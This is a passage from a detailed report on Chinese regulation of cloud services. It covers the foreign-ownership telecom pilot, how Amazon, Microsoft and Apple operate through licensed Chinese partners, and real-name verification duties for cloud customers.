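If its application succeeds, the subsidiary receives a "pilot approval" instead of the ordinary licence. White & Case presumes the two have the same legal effect and expects the approval to last five years. The Dutch group then owns the whole business and keeps the profits. It can sign a contract with a university in Chengdu, 1,700 kilometres away, and let the university train models on the machines in Pudong.

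The subsidiary cannot put servers in Chengdu or in the inland provinces where electricity is cheaper. To open a site in Beijing, it would need to set up another company there and obtain another approval. If the university also wants to buy an internet connection from the Dutch group, the subsidiary must refuse because Chengdu is outside its area. If the group wants to add online payroll software, which Bird & Bird places under B21, it needs approval for that service too.

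In neighbouring Suzhou, the same group could own a data-centre building and rent it to a Chinese operator, but it could hold shares in the operator only if it had a Hong Kong or Macao subsidiary that met the CEPA conditions.

### Who has received approvals

MIIT approved the first 13 companies on 28 February 2025. Four were in Beijing, four in Shanghai, three in Shenzhen and two in Hainan, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China expands foreign investment in telecom sector with pilot program in Shanghai* (2025). Beijing Municipal Government's *Ten Foreign-funded Enterprises Approved for Value-added Telecommunications Services Pilot* (2025) reports that Beijing had ten by mid-July, 40 percent of the national total, which implies about 25 nationwide. On 3 June 2026, MIIT announced that 166 companies had approvals, according to Xinhua's *China issues approvals to 166 foreign-invested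 enterprises for value-added telecom services* (2026).

The pilot's 166 companies made up roughly 5 percent of the more than 3,100 foreign-invested telecom companies operating in China by then. The total had been 2,343 at the end of 2024, according to Simmons & Simmons' *China's Telecom Evolution* (2025). Most foreign companies still enter Chinese telecoms by the older routes, since the pilot companies would make up less than a quarter of the increase even if all of them were new to the sector.

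It is much harder to find out which companies can sell computing power. MIIT did not disclose which services it had approved for each of the first 13 companies. White & Case asked the ministry and its local offices, and got the impression that most had permission for information services and that none appeared to be a data-centre operator. The companies that law firms and the press have named are consistent with this. They include the aircraft maker Airbus, the engineering group Siemens, the business-data company Dun & Bradstreet and a financial-technology subsidiary of the bank HSBC. Such companies may want to run an online service for their own customers, but have little reason to rent out servers.

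Of the companies that received approval, T-Systems, the IT services arm of Deutsche Telekom, is the most likely to be a cloud provider. Bird & Bird counts "cloud service providers" among the recipients, but a company that sells cloud services elsewhere may have received approval for something else in China. Beijing's city government named internet access and online data processing as the services that its ten companies could offer.

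Tesla and Equinix have also shown interest. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Foreign access to value-added telecom services expanded* (2024) reported that Tesla was among the first participants when the pilot opened, and White & Case lists it as an applicant for data-centre approval. Bird & Bird mentions Equinix. Neither is among the companies named in the first batch.

The June 2026 announcement listed data centres among the services that the 166 companies can provide, so some may well have approval to run them, but the ministry gave no breakdown. None of the published accounts names Amazon, Microsoft or Google as a recipient, although Simmons & Simmons had singled out Amazon's cloud business as one that could now drop its local partner.

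### How Shanghai plans to supervise the pilot

Circular 107 gives the local MIIT offices the job of collecting reports from pilot companies and carrying out random checks. Local governments have to pay for staff, upgrade the systems that monitor information security and build new ones. In Shanghai, this led to a large purchase. In October 2025, Pudong New Area's government procurement centre (2025) invited bids for a "pilot opening management platform" (*上海市增值电信业务试点开放管理平台建设项目*), with a budget of 59,015,300 yuan, or about US$8.5 million. The platform is for MIIT's Shanghai office, and has seven parts:

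- an information-security system, which gathers data on data-centre and internet-access companies, their active web addresses, their traffic and their access logs;
- a system for the registration of websites, apps, domain names and IP addresses;
- a machine-room system, which also collects information on Shanghai's computing resources and on trade in them;
- a system for local network resources, which tracks how data-centre companies receive, use and sublet their connections;
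- a system for international cables, gateways and leased lines;
- a system that monitors cross-border telecom services;
- a general supervision system, which links the others and displays 33 indicators on a dashboard, including licence applications, computing centres and the safety of their operation.

The procurement list includes 79 application servers, 25 servers for traffic analysis and 50 small terminals with software that measures the quality of connections to computing centres. All the hardware must be Chinese. The information-security system should also detect unauthorised cross-border connections and monitor generative AI applications, both foreign ones and those registered in China.

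The platform is large for one named after a pilot that had four approved companies in Shanghai as of that February. According to the specification, this is because most of its parts cover the city's whole telecom market, including Chinese companies. Foreign ownership prompted the funding, but the platform's stated purpose is comprehensive supervision by the Shanghai office.

The documents describe what the buyer ordered, so they don't prove that any of it works. Bids closed on 12 November 2025 and the winner had up to 12 months from signing the contract, so even a supplier that met the deadline would finish around the end of 2026.

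### Whether the opening matters

MIIT says the pilot is meant to bring Chinese rules closer to demanding international trade agreements and to stimulate competition. In June 2026 it added that foreign companies would give Chinese consumers a wider choice of telecom services and products. The argument is strongest for multinationals already in China. Limits on sending data abroad push them to store more of it in China, and they can now run the systems themselves, without a Chinese partner or a VIE. Hainan offers a further incentive, since data centres there can send data collected outside China back abroad without the usual approvals.

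"I don't think there will be a significant impact on the domestic market," said Yang Guang of the consultancy Omdia, quoted in Jiang (2026), *China courts foreign firms with telecoms opening as US tightens curbs*. Yang pointed out that the services in the pilot were already fiercely contested and that the easing applied only in the pilot areas. Simmons & Simmons warns of competition from Huawei, Alibaba's cloud business and Tencent. Mondaq's *Wholly foreign owned cloud service in China becomes feasible* adds that even with permission to enter, a company must decide whether it can bear the cost of building and running a cloud on its own.

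The approvals so far support Yang's view on cloud computing. The rise from 13 approved companies to 166 in 15 months shows real demand, but the identifiable demand comes mostly from companies whose main business is something other than cloud computing. A large foreign cloud provider would have to build or rent everything inside one pilot area, accept that MIIT could close the pilot there, and win customers from Chinese rivals with data centres all over the country, so staying with its existing partner may look easier.

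More pilot areas would change that calculation, especially if they included cheap inland sites. Circular 107 allows MIIT to add areas when it judges the time right, and in a February 2025 plan to stabilise foreign investment, the government promised to do so "in due course". In June 2026 the ministry still listed only the original four but promised further measures. English-language news outlets had reported no new areas by early December.

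## How Amazon, Microsoft and Apple operate through Chinese partners

Amazon, Microsoft and Apple each offer a cloud service in mainland China through a Chinese operating partner, which holds the B11 licence and is the legal provider. The American company supplies the technology. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, attributes all three partnerships to the limits on foreign ownership.

### How the partnership works

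*China Looks To Tighten The Regulation Of Cloud Services* (2017), a briefing by the law firm Morrison & Foerster, describes the usual arrangement. The foreign company licenses its brand to the Chinese operator and provides the cloud technology. Their contract gives the foreign company some control over the service packages, marketing, quality, hardware and software platform, and data. Customers pay the operator, which pays the foreign company licence fees, rent or consulting fees. To customers, the service looks almost the same as the one the foreign company offers elsewhere.

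The Chinese operator bears the legal responsibilities. It signs the contract with the customer, opens the account, runs the service and answers to MIIT and the police. Unlike the licence holder in a VIE, the operator is an independent business, and the foreign company's influence comes from its ability to withdraw its technology.

The arrangement can come close to being illegal, because MIIT's 2017 circular forbids a company to lend its licence under the label of technical cooperation. There is no precise test for when cooperation becomes lending. Based on its experience with a similarly worded 2006 notice, the law firm Morrison & Foerster saw a risk where the foreign partner does most of the work and the operator merely signs the contracts as a front.

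### MIIT's draft notice of November 2016

MIIT tried to draw the line more clearly in a draft notice on the cloud market, which it published on 24 November 2016 with a month for comments. It proposed several rules for operators that cooperate with foreign companies:

- The operator must report the cooperation to MIIT.
- The operator must sign contracts with customers itself, and the foreign partner may not sign any.
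- The service may not carry the foreign partner's trademark alone.
- The operator may not illegally give its partner customers' personal information or network data.
- The operator may not lease or transfer its licence to the partner in any form, or provide it with premises, facilities or other resources for an illegal telecom business.

The rule on contracts was potentially the most disruptive. Morrison & Foerster thought it could cover software licences as well as subscriptions, so a foreign company might have been unable to ask users to accept even its standard licence terms. The trademark rule was easier to meet, since a company could add the operator's name to its own. The rule on customer data depended on the word "illegally", which the draft did not explain, so foreign engineers would have been unsure how much data they could look at when fixing a fault.

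The draft also required a platform serving mainland users to be on the mainland. The platform's servers could connect to foreign networks only through gateways that MIIT had approved, not through a virtual private network, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2016). Foreign investors who wanted to operate a cloud themselves would have had to set up a foreign-invested telecom company and obtain a licence, according to the law firm Hunton. MIIT hardly ever granted such companies a data-centre licence, so the draft would have restricted foreign companies' work through Chinese partners while leaving them almost no way to operate on their own.

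Lawyers disagreed about which services the draft covered. Stratford, Chen and Luo (2016), in *How China's Draft Regulations Will Control Cloud Services*, thought its definition could cover infrastructure, platforms and software. Norton Rose Fulbright thought it covered infrastructure and platforms, and arguably software. Morrison & Foerster thought it covered platforms and software, but doubted that it covered bare infrastructure. If Morrison & Foerster was right, a foreign company that helped a Chinese partner rent out plain servers might have escaped the new rules on partnerships, although the partner would still have needed a B11 licence.

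Stratford and colleagues expected the draft to force most existing partnerships, if not all, to restructure. But Morrison & Foerster pointed out that the draft did not ban partnerships as such and at least showed which ones were safe. It thought partnerships where the operator did very little were in the most trouble. BSA, a software industry group, objected that foreign companies had been operating legally through partnerships and that MIIT gave no justification for restricting their use of brands, contracts and data.

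MIIT officials defended the draft at a January 2017 meeting with the European Chamber, which represents European businesses in China. According to the chamber's *Meeting with MIIT on Notice on Regulating the Operation Behaviour* (2017), the officials said they wanted to give companies more certainty by defining what the companies could not do.

MIIT does not appear to have adopted the draft notice, but its circular of January 2017 contains a similar ban on lending licences, which is in force. The circular did not tell provincial authorities to act against signing customers directly, using only a foreign brand or sharing customer data. Foreign companies still had good reason to treat the draft as a guide to what the ministry disliked, and the deals that followed over the next 15 months moved in the same direction.

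### Amazon with Sinnet and NWCD

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has two regions in mainland China. Beijing Sinnet Technology, an internet company listed in Shenzhen, operates the one in Beijing. Ningxia Western Cloud Data Technology (NWCD) operates the other, which opened in December 2017 in Ningxia, in the north-west.

Sinnet was already the local provider of AWS when it bought Amazon's cloud equipment. A lawyer quoted by Asialaw, a legal magazine, dates the arrangement to around August 2016, when Amazon renewed its cooperation with Sinnet and authorised it to provide AWS services with Amazon's technical support. In November 2017, Sinnet announced that it would buy servers, IT equipment and other cloud assets from Amazon for up to 2 billion yuan, then about US$301 million, according to China Daily's *Sinnet to buy cloud hardware from Amazon* (2017). Yicai Global's *China's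 Sinnet Technology Inks USD301 Mln Deal to Provide Cloud Services* reported that the seller was a mainland subsidiary, Amazon Connect Technology Services (Beijing), and that the two companies agreed on a sale by instalments.

Early press reports overstated Amazon's deal. Reuters' *Amazon Is Selling Its Cloud Services in China to a Local Partner* (2017) described the purchase of a whole business unit. Fox Business' *Amazon to Sell Part of Its Cloud Business in China* carried a correction that Amazon was selling equipment, not the entire business. Amazon kept the intellectual property, according to AWSInsider (2017), and denied that it was leaving China.

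AWS explained the sale by saying that Chinese law forbids foreign companies to own or operate certain technology used to provide cloud services. The ban on operating follows from the licensing rules, but the ban on owning is harder to trace to them, because foreign investors could legally own data-centre buildings and lease them to Chinese operators. One possible explanation is that the older part of category B11 includes renting out servers. If Amazon's subsidiary had kept the machines and rented them to Sinnet, it might have needed a licence that MIIT would not grant. The timing fits this explanation, since Sinnet made its announcement seven weeks before MIIT's deadline of 1 January 2018 for cloud sellers without the right licence.

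Sinnet therefore owns the equipment it bought under the agreement, while Amazon owns the software that runs on it. It is less clear who owns the machines in Ningxia. Accounts in the two Chinese regions are separate from AWS accounts elsewhere, so a German carmaker that already uses AWS in Frankfurt has to open a new account for Beijing or Ningxia and contract with the Chinese operator.

The operator, Sinnet or NWCD, holds the customer's contract, identity documents and bills, so the police would send it any request about that customer. Customers can limit what the operator can hand over by encrypting data before uploading it and keeping the keys elsewhere. This works well for storage but much less well for computing, because a server normally has to decrypt data to process it.

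### Microsoft with 21Vianet

Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, is also a separate service in mainland China, with its own accounts. 21Vianet, a Chinese data-centre company, operates it through a subsidiary called Blue Cloud.

Microsoft's compliance guidance for Azure customers in China shows how much of the regulators' work falls to the operator, 21Vianet. A business must provide its state-registered business licence to open an account. A customer that launches a website must file it with MIIT and then register it separately with the police within 30 days. If the customer misses the police deadline, 21Vianet can cut off access to the site.

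Microsoft suggests the 21Vianet service to companies that are, or are likely to become, critical information infrastructure operators, because the service helps them keep data on the mainland as the law requires. Companies that may legally send their data abroad might prefer Microsoft's global cloud. Microsoft leaves the choice, and the responsibility for complying with the law, to the customer.

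The guidance does not cover who owns the servers, who controls the encryption keys or how police requests are handled. The police would presumably go to 21Vianet first, since it verifies customers and operates the service.

### Apple's iCloud with its Guizhou partner

iCloud stores the photos, messages, documents and backups of people who own Apple devices, so Apple's partnership affects ordinary consumers far more than the other two. In January 2018, Apple announced that a company in the south-western province of Guizhou would take over iCloud for all mainland accounts on 28 February. Caixin Global's *Apple Hands Off China iCloud Data Operations* (2018) describes the company, Guizhou-Cloud Big Data or GCBD, as state-owned. Apple had formed the partnership as part of a US$1 billion investment in a data centre. Users who objected could close their iCloud account or choose another country for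 it, MacRumors (2018) reported.

Tom's Hardware's *China Telecom Will Manage Apple's iCloud in China* quotes an earlier statement in which Apple said it had argued unsuccessfully against applying the new laws to iCloud. Apple then had to comply or withdraw the service, and it thought withdrawing would leave Chinese customers with less security and privacy.

Apple's *iCloud operated by GCBD Terms and Conditions*, last revised on 14 September 2026, are a contract between the user and AIPO Cloud (Guizhou) Technology. The terms call this company GCBD, an abbreviation that Apple's older guidelines for police used for Guizhou-Cloud Big Data Industry Development. Chinese law governs the contract, and disputes go to arbitration in Beijing.

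Apple's remaining role is larger than it might appear. It owns the software, and its subsidiary Apple Technology Services (Guizhou) may support GCBD. Whenever an Apple company provides support, Apple has the same legal position as an additional party to the contract. MIIT's 2016 draft would have barred foreign partners from contracting with users, so MIIT might have objected to that clause.

Apple also provides the user's Apple Account, which is not part of GCBD's service. This was less clear in 2018, when *Apple Turns Over China iCloud Services to State-Owned Data Firm* (O'Donnell, 2018) reported that the new terms also handed over the operation of Apple ID, as the account was then called. Apple now assigns people to GCBD by the country set in their account. If a user changes the setting from mainland China to France, for example, GCBD transfers the content to Apple and then deletes its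 copy. The service also differs slightly on the mainland, where iCloud+ does not include Private Relay, a feature that hides a user's internet address.

The iCloud content sits on servers belonging to GCBD or other companies. Apple confirmed that the content moved to China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, in July 2018. Tom's Hardware exaggerated when it called this a government takeover of iCloud, because GCBD remained the provider and was already state-owned.

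The current terms let GCBD access users' stored data and disclose it under applicable law. The 2018 terms, in O'Donnell's translation, gave this access to both Apple and GCBD, but the corresponding sentence now names only GCBD. Other clauses let GCBD hand over content in response to a legal request, or if it believes in good faith that this is necessary to protect someone's rights, property or safety.

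#### Who holds the keys

Apple encrypts the iCloud data it stores, so who can decrypt the data matters more than where it is kept, a point the cryptographer Matthew Green made in *Apple in China* (Cryptography Engineering, 2018). Outside China, Apple already stored most iCloud data with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which could not read it. A Chinese company could also have stored the data without being able to read it, provided that Apple kept the keys out of its reach.

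Reports from 2018 suggest that the keys moved to China. BGR's *Apple Kowtows To China By Storing iCloud Data Locally* and MacRumors both reported that they were stored at a facility there that GCBD managed. However, according to another report from that year, available here only as quoted by a forum user, Despegar, Apple confirmed that it still held the keys and that neither GCBD nor China Telecom had them.

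Both accounts could be true, because Apple could control keys that are physically in China. In its Chinese-language guidelines for foreign police, Apple makes the general statement that it keeps the keys in its American data centres for data it can decrypt. But it also directs police to GCBD for mainland iCloud accounts, so the general statement may not apply to those accounts.

iCloud users can limit what whoever holds the server keys can read by turning on Advanced Data Protection, which the mainland terms include. It extends end-to-end encryption to backups, photos, notes and files, so only the user's own devices can decrypt them. That party can still read email, contacts and calendars.

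### The three cases compared

| | Amazon | Microsoft | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed operator | Sinnet in Beijing, NWCD in Ningxia | 21Vianet | GCBD |
| Equipment | Sinnet owns what it bought from Amazon; unclear in Ningxia | Unclear | Servers of GCBD or other companies |
| Customer records | The operator | The operator | GCBD for iCloud, Apple for the account |
| Separate accounts | Yes | Yes | No, but content is separate |
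| Encryption keys | Customers can keep their own for stored data | Customers can keep their own for stored data | Disputed; users can choose end-to-end encryption for much of their data |
| First stop for the police | The operator | The operator, presumably | GCBD for iCloud data, Apple for other records |

### Does a partner protect the foreign company?

The operating partner takes on the most direct legal exposure. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to assist the police, and the partner operates the service and holds the records. An officer investigating an AWS customer in Beijing can get the customer's name and bills from Sinnet without contacting Amazon in Seattle. If asked, Amazon can reply that it does not have the contract or the account.

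That protection covers only what the partner runs. Apple's instruction to contact GCBD applies to iCloud data, so Chinese police still need Apple for the rest. Apple's transparency report for the second half of 2025 lists 1,260 requests from the mainland about particular devices. These requests covered 422,030 devices, nearly four-fifths of the worldwide total, and the police received data in response to 94 percent of them. Apple says it regularly receives requests covering many devices for fraud investigations. The responses can show who registered a device or when it connected to Apple's services.

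The American companies also have subsidiaries and staff on the mainland. If a partner could not decrypt data because the American company controlled the software, the police could pressure that company's local subsidiary. Contracts between the companies and their partners divide the work, but they cannot prevent the authorities from making demands of either side.

### Does a partner give the state more access?

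Critics argue the opposite, that these partnerships give the Chinese state data it could not otherwise get. Amnesty International argued in 2018 that China's repressive legal environment was making it difficult for Apple to keep its privacy promises. Reisinger (2018) reported in *Here's When Apple Will Hand Over Chinese iCloud Data* that Apple had promised to maintain the same encryption and not to build a "backdoor" for third parties. But the police do not need a backdoor if the operator can decrypt the data and has to comply with their request.

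The English version of Apple's *Legal Process Guidelines* for police outside the United States requires any foreign request for account content to comply with American law, except in emergencies. The corresponding Chinese passage adds that requests about mainland iCloud accounts have gone to GCBD since 28 February 2018. Before then, BGR notes, Chinese police had to go through the American legal system to obtain the content of those accounts.

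Apple's figures suggest that the new route works. In the second half of 2025, mainland authorities made 441 requests covering 2,461 accounts, and in 293 cases they obtained content such as photos, emails or backups. The United States and Brazil obtained content more often, while all other countries together did so 37 times. These figures exclude emergency requests and more than 2,000 British warrants for content under a treaty with the United States, which Apple counts separately. The table does not show whether Apple or GCBD answered each request, but the 293 disclosures mean that somebody could read those accounts.

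Apple or GCBD challenged or rejected only three of the 441 requests, while Apple contested 13 percent worldwide. The low rate casts doubt on Apple's claim to review requests carefully, but it does not prove that the reviews in China are a formality, because requests from British police were refused just as rarely. In the first half of 2019, Apple gave more account data to China than to any other country, according to TechNode (2020), but the mainland is no longer an especially large source of account requests. By late 2025, American requests covered more than 20 times as many accounts as Chinese requests. None of these figures would include access that bypassed the formal procedure.

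Apple runs iCloud itself in Brazil, and the authorities there still obtained content in 1,942 of 3,952 requests, so a government evidently doesn't need a local operating partner to get user data. The same would be true in China if Apple held its own licence there, since a fully foreign-owned provider has the same duty to assist the police. The Chinese police probably gained easier access to iCloud through the combination of data stored in China, keys that somebody could use to answer Chinese requests, and a provider under Chinese law. The partnership supplied the provider under Chinese law and made it harder for Apple to refuse requests by invoking American law.

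The case against Amazon and Microsoft is weaker. Their Chinese services have separate accounts, and businesses usually choose them because they want servers on the mainland. Without AWS or Azure, many would rent from Alibaba or Tencent, whose records the police can reach just as easily. When a foreign company moves its Chinese operations from a global cloud to a mainland one, the state does gain access to its data, but that would happen with any mainland provider.

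### What the pilot has changed

By late 2026, the Circular 107 pilot had not visibly changed any of the three arrangements. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft was known to have received approval, and GCBD was still the provider in the terms Apple revised that September.

One obstacle to operating without a Chinese partner is that pilot companies must keep their facilities inside the pilot areas. AWS could apply to run its Beijing region itself, but Ningxia is outside the pilot, so Amazon would have to either leave that region to NWCD or move its customers. Guizhou is also outside the pilot, so Apple would have to move its users' data to one of the four areas to operate iCloud alone.

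Apple and Amazon would also gain little protection from Chinese demands by operating without local partners. They would keep more of the revenue and control their own staff and machines, but the police would send requests directly to the companies.

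## Real-name verification of cloud customers

Every cloud provider on the mainland, whoever owns it, has to find out who its customers are before it serves them. The general rule is Article 26 of the Cybersecurity Law. It applies to network operators that do any of the following for users:

- provide network access or domain name registration;
- connect landline or mobile phones;
- provide services "such as information publication or instant messaging", in CSET's translation.

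The operator must require the user to provide their true identity when it signs the agreement or confirms the service. If the user doesn't, the operator may not provide the service.

Under Article 64, the authorities first order an operator that breaks this rule to correct its conduct. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, they fine it 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about US$7,000 to US$73,000). They may also suspend its business, close its website or revoke its licence. The managers and employees directly responsible pay 10,000 to 100,000 yuan each. For a large cloud company, the fine is minor compared with losing its B11 licence, which it could not survive.

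### Does Article 26 cover a rented server?

The list in Article 26 doesn't mention servers, storage or computing power, so on a narrow reading, a company that rents out bare machines has no duty under it. For example, a customer who rents eight GPUs to train a model isn't publishing information, sending messages, or getting a phone line or domain name. The drafters could easily have added hosting, since MIIT's 2015 Catalogue already had a category for it when the legislature passed the law in 2016.

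On a broad reading, "network access" covers renting out a server, because the server reaches the internet through the provider's lines. The words "such as" also leave the end of the list open. This reading works well for a server that hosts a website and less well for a cluster of AI chips used only for calculations, although the customer still has to log in to the cluster remotely.

Cloud companies adopted the broad reading. Microsoft tells Azure customers in China that online service providers must verify users' real names, without distinguishing between types of service. Amazon Web Services China cites both the Cybersecurity Law and the Anti-Terrorism Law. A provider had little reason to test the narrow reading, because checking a customer takes a few minutes and it could lose its licence over a mistake.

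### The 2022 fraud law

The National People's Congress' *Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022), which took effect on 1 December 2022, removed most of the doubt about whether cloud customers must verify their identities. Article 21 requires telecom companies and internet service providers to obtain users' real identities before they provide certain services, and bans them from serving anyone who refuses. The third group of listed services includes "server hosting, space rental, cloud services". The duty applies even without any suspicion of fraud, so a university renting GPUs to study proteins must also identify itself.

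The fraud law doesn't define cloud services. A company that sells GPU time over the internet would struggle to argue that it offers something else, because MIIT defines cloud computing by shared resources and use on demand. Hongjing, which delivers rented AI servers to its customers' own computing centres, has a better argument, since it may not be providing an internet service. Either way, it knows its customers' names from their contracts.

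The fraud law's penalties are also heavier than those in the Cybersecurity Law. Under Article 41, a minor breach can bring a warning or a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. Fines for a serious breach range from 500,000 to 5 million yuan, and the upper limit is ten times the maximum in the Cybersecurity Law. The authorities may also suspend the business or revoke its licence. Responsible individuals can be fined up to 200,000 yuan. Article 49 refers to the Cybersecurity Law only for matters that the fraud law doesn't cover, so a regulator dealing with a cloud company would normally start with the fraud law.

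Article 21 requires a cloud provider to know a customer's legal identity, but not to ask what the customer will run or who stands behind a company that signs up. A shell company with genuine papers can therefore pass. Article 15 of the same law requires more of banks and payment companies. They must investigate clients when the clients open an account and throughout the relationship, and identify the beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately own or control a company. Bankers call this "know your customer".

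Providers have a duty of reasonable care under Article 25. They must watch for customers who use server hosting, network storage and similar services to support fraud, and act against them. Under Article 22 they must check an account again if their monitoring suggests a link to fraud. When the police or the telecom authority identify a phone card that fraudsters have used, providers must check every account registered with it. These duties concern fraud, so a customer who trained a dangerous AI model without defrauding anyone would not trigger them.

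### Opening an account as an individual

Neither law prescribes how to check identities, so each company has designed its own method. Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese provider, publishes the most detailed instructions. According to its sign-up guide, *Step 1*, a person can create an account with just a phone number but cannot add money or buy anything until the identity check is complete. The phone number is already linked to a real identity, because Article 9 of the fraud law requires carriers to register the real identities of phone users.

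Alibaba Cloud's *Individual identity verification* describes two ways to verify customers on the mainland site, both through Alipay, the payment app of an Alibaba affiliate. In the quicker one, the customer scans a code with Alipay and agrees to let the app share the identity it has on file. In the other, the customer enters a name and ID number and, once these pass a check, scans their face.

Either version requires a verified Alipay account, and Alipay, as a payment company, has to follow the stricter rules in Article 15. Alibaba Cloud therefore relies on verification that Alipay has already done. Alibaba Cloud's instructions don't name the database used to check the ID number. The payment account can differ from the one used for verification, so a relative or a company may pay for a server registered to somebody else.

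Alibaba Cloud's *Identity verification overview* bars children under 14 from verifying an account. It limits each ID card to six accounts and each company to ten, though a customer who needs more can ask an account manager. Individuals have access to fewer products than companies. Tencent Cloud allows each person at most three accounts, according to its *Regarding Personal Authentication*.

### Opening an account as a Chinese company

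Alibaba Cloud offers companies four methods of real-name verification. Two require action by the legal representative, the person a Chinese company registers as entitled to act in its name.

| Method | What the company provides | Who has to act | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face scan | Company name or registration code | Legal representative, using Alipay | A few minutes |
| Bank deposit | Bank details, photo of the business licence, an employee's Alipay account | Any employee | 1 to 7 business days |
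| Legal representative's Alipay | Photo of the business licence | Legal representative | 1 to 3 business days |
| Company's Alipay | Photo of the business licence | Whoever uses the company's Alipay account | 1 to 3 business days |

To verify a company by bank deposit, Alibaba Cloud sends a small sum to the company's account to confirm that the account is genuine. The face scan is probably the best evidence that the head of the company knows about the purchase, since an employee can complete the deposit check alone. Alibaba Cloud notes that delays in data synchronisation do not affect newly registered companies that use the face scan. This suggests that other methods compare the company's details with a copy of official registration records, which may be some days out of date.

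Amazon's service in China accepts only organisations. The customer uploads a business licence, which the system checks automatically, according to Amazon Web Services China. If the check fails twice, or if the customer insists that the details are right, a person reviews the application within two business days.

The customer must also name an information security administrator who has a mainland mobile number and whose name matches an identity document. The administrator must be able to speak to regulators in Chinese and have the authority to deal with emergencies. Amazon's examples of emergencies include illegal content, attacks, the illegal use of virtual private networks and websites that lack a filing. This gives the authorities a contact, but that person may have little say over what the company computes.

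Cloud providers usually verify the company that holds an account, not the people who use it. A customer that has verified its main account with Tencent Cloud can create sub-accounts that inherit its identity without separate checks. A laboratory with 200 researchers can therefore appear to its provider as one verified customer. The provider may be able to see which sub-account started a job, but only the laboratory can reliably identify the person who used that sub-account.

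### Customers from abroad

A foreign company with a mainland subsidiary can use the subsidiary's business licence and follow the same steps as a Chinese company. Amazon also accepts the registration certificate of a foreign company's representative office.

A company without a presence in China can buy from Alibaba Cloud's international site. In *Enterprise identity verification*, Alibaba Cloud asks for the company's home-country registration document, registration number and address. The home country must match the one on the account. Staff review the papers by hand, usually within three business days. A customer who wants machines in mainland China must tick a box, which starts a separate compliance review. Alibaba Cloud doesn't explain what that review examines.

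Individuals follow a similar route with a passport or driver's licence. Tencent Cloud's *Identity Verification Overview* also lists ID cards and work permits. Customers submit photographs of these documents, and neither company mentions a face scan or a check with the foreign government that issued them. The evidence of a foreign customer's identity is therefore weaker than that for a Chinese citizen, whose ID number the provider can check and whose face Alipay can scan.

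Amazon's cloud customers without a Chinese entity can also use an account that a partner sets up under its own company, according to AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to AWS China*. AppInChina sells this service. Under this arrangement, the operator's records list the partner as the account holder, and the authorities would have to ask the partner for the foreign company's name.

Identity checks depend on where the servers are. Alibaba Cloud's *Individual identity verification*, written for its international site, recommends the Hong Kong region to people who want to serve mainland users without an identity check. Tencent Cloud likewise requires verification for mainland services but not for those in Hong Kong, Macao or Taiwan. Customers there still leave traces, such as a phone number or a payment card. But Chinese real-name rules do not cover a Chinese cloud company's services outside the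 mainland, and renting its GPUs there may involve a much lighter check than renting the same chips in Shanghai.

### Filing a website with MIIT and the police

A customer who puts a website on a rented server has to identify itself again through ICP filing, which registers a website or app with MIIT. The customer files through its hosting provider, and a domain name may not go online without a filing. According to Microsoft, a filed domain must also point to a filed internet address. The filing therefore links a person to a domain and the domain to an internet address.

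Huawei Cloud's *Personal Data Protection* lists 21 items that its filing system collects, all of them compulsory:

- the organisation's name, type, registration document, document number and addresses;
- the website's name, domain, type, service, language, internet address and any approvals it needed in advance;
- the name, identity document, mobile number and email address of the person in charge;
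- photographs of the documents, plus a face photo and verification video of the person in charge.

The customer submits this material to the provincial telecom authority through Huawei. MIIT requires Huawei to keep the data, including any face video, for five years after the customer cancels the filing or closes the account. Huawei then deletes it.

Under Article 12 of the Ministry of Public Security's Decree No. 33 on internet security, a website's owner must also register it with the police within 30 days of its launch. Companies file where they actually operate and individuals where they live, so a shop in Harbin with a website in a Shanghai data centre files with the Harbin police. Azure's Chinese operator can enforce this duty by cutting off a site whose owner misses the deadline.

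The name verified for a cloud account can differ from the name in a website filing. Alibaba Cloud lets one account manage several domains that belong to different people or companies, and it verifies the owner of each domain separately. A web agency may therefore hold the account while its clients are named in the filings.

The authorities learn little about AI training from ICP filings, because a customer who rents GPUs, logs in privately and publishes no website has no domain to file. MIIT and the police can use filings to find out who runs a chatbot's public website, but the company that trained the model on rented chips may appear only in its cloud provider's customer records.

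### The national online identity service

Article 26 of the Cybersecurity Law also commits the state to a "trusted online identity" strategy. Its main product is a government app for proving one's identity online, governed by rules that took effect in July 2025. A website that accepts the app doesn't need to collect the user's name and ID number itself.

In Tsinghua University's guide for its account holders, the user installs the app and applies for an online identity, which requires a phone that can read the chip in an identity document. Users without such a phone may borrow one, since they only have to do this once. They then scan a code on the university's website and complete a face check by blinking, turning their head and opening their mouth. After that, they can use the app to log in or reset a password.

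The app accepts seven documents, which cover mainland citizens, residents of Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, Chinese citizens living abroad, and foreigners with permanent residence in China. An engineer with only a German passport cannot use it. The app is also not designed to verify companies, which limits its value for cloud services because many customers are businesses. It could confirm the identity of a legal representative or security administrator, but the provider would still need the business licence.

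Under Article 33 of the fraud law, using the service is voluntary, and providers may use it to recheck an account they suspect of involvement in fraud. Alibaba Cloud's instructions for individuals still list only checks through Alipay.

The app could improve privacy, because fewer companies would hold copies of identity documents that they might leak. But one state service would handle checks for many unrelated websites, and if it kept records of those checks, the police could easily find out where a person has accounts. This is relevant to Human Rights Watch's warning about tracing users across platforms.

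### Rented and borrowed accounts

A buyer can avoid all these checks by using an account that somebody else has verified. Article 31 of the fraud law prohibits the illegal sale, rental or lending of phone cards, bank accounts, "Internet account, etc." It also prohibits helping someone else pass a real-name check and opening an account under another person's identity or through an invented agency relationship. A cloud account almost certainly counts as an internet account, and the open-ended "etc." would cover it otherwise.

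The authorities confiscate the income from renting out a verified account and fine the offender one to ten times that amount. If the income is below 20,000 yuan, the fine can be up to 200,000 yuan. A student who rents out an account for 3,000 yuan could therefore lose the money and be fined more than 60 times as much. In serious cases the police may also detain the offender for up to 15 days. They can have the offence entered in the person's credit record, which may lead providers to restrict existing accounts or refuse new ones.

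The word "illegally" allows for ordinary business uses. An employer is unlikely to be punished for giving staff sub-accounts. The case is less clear for a partner that opens an Amazon account for a foreign client, but it would be odd to call this illegal, since the partner uses its own genuine identity and Amazon's partner programme provides for the arrangement. The partner should still know exactly who its client is and keep proof in case the client commits a crime, because the account is in the partner's name.

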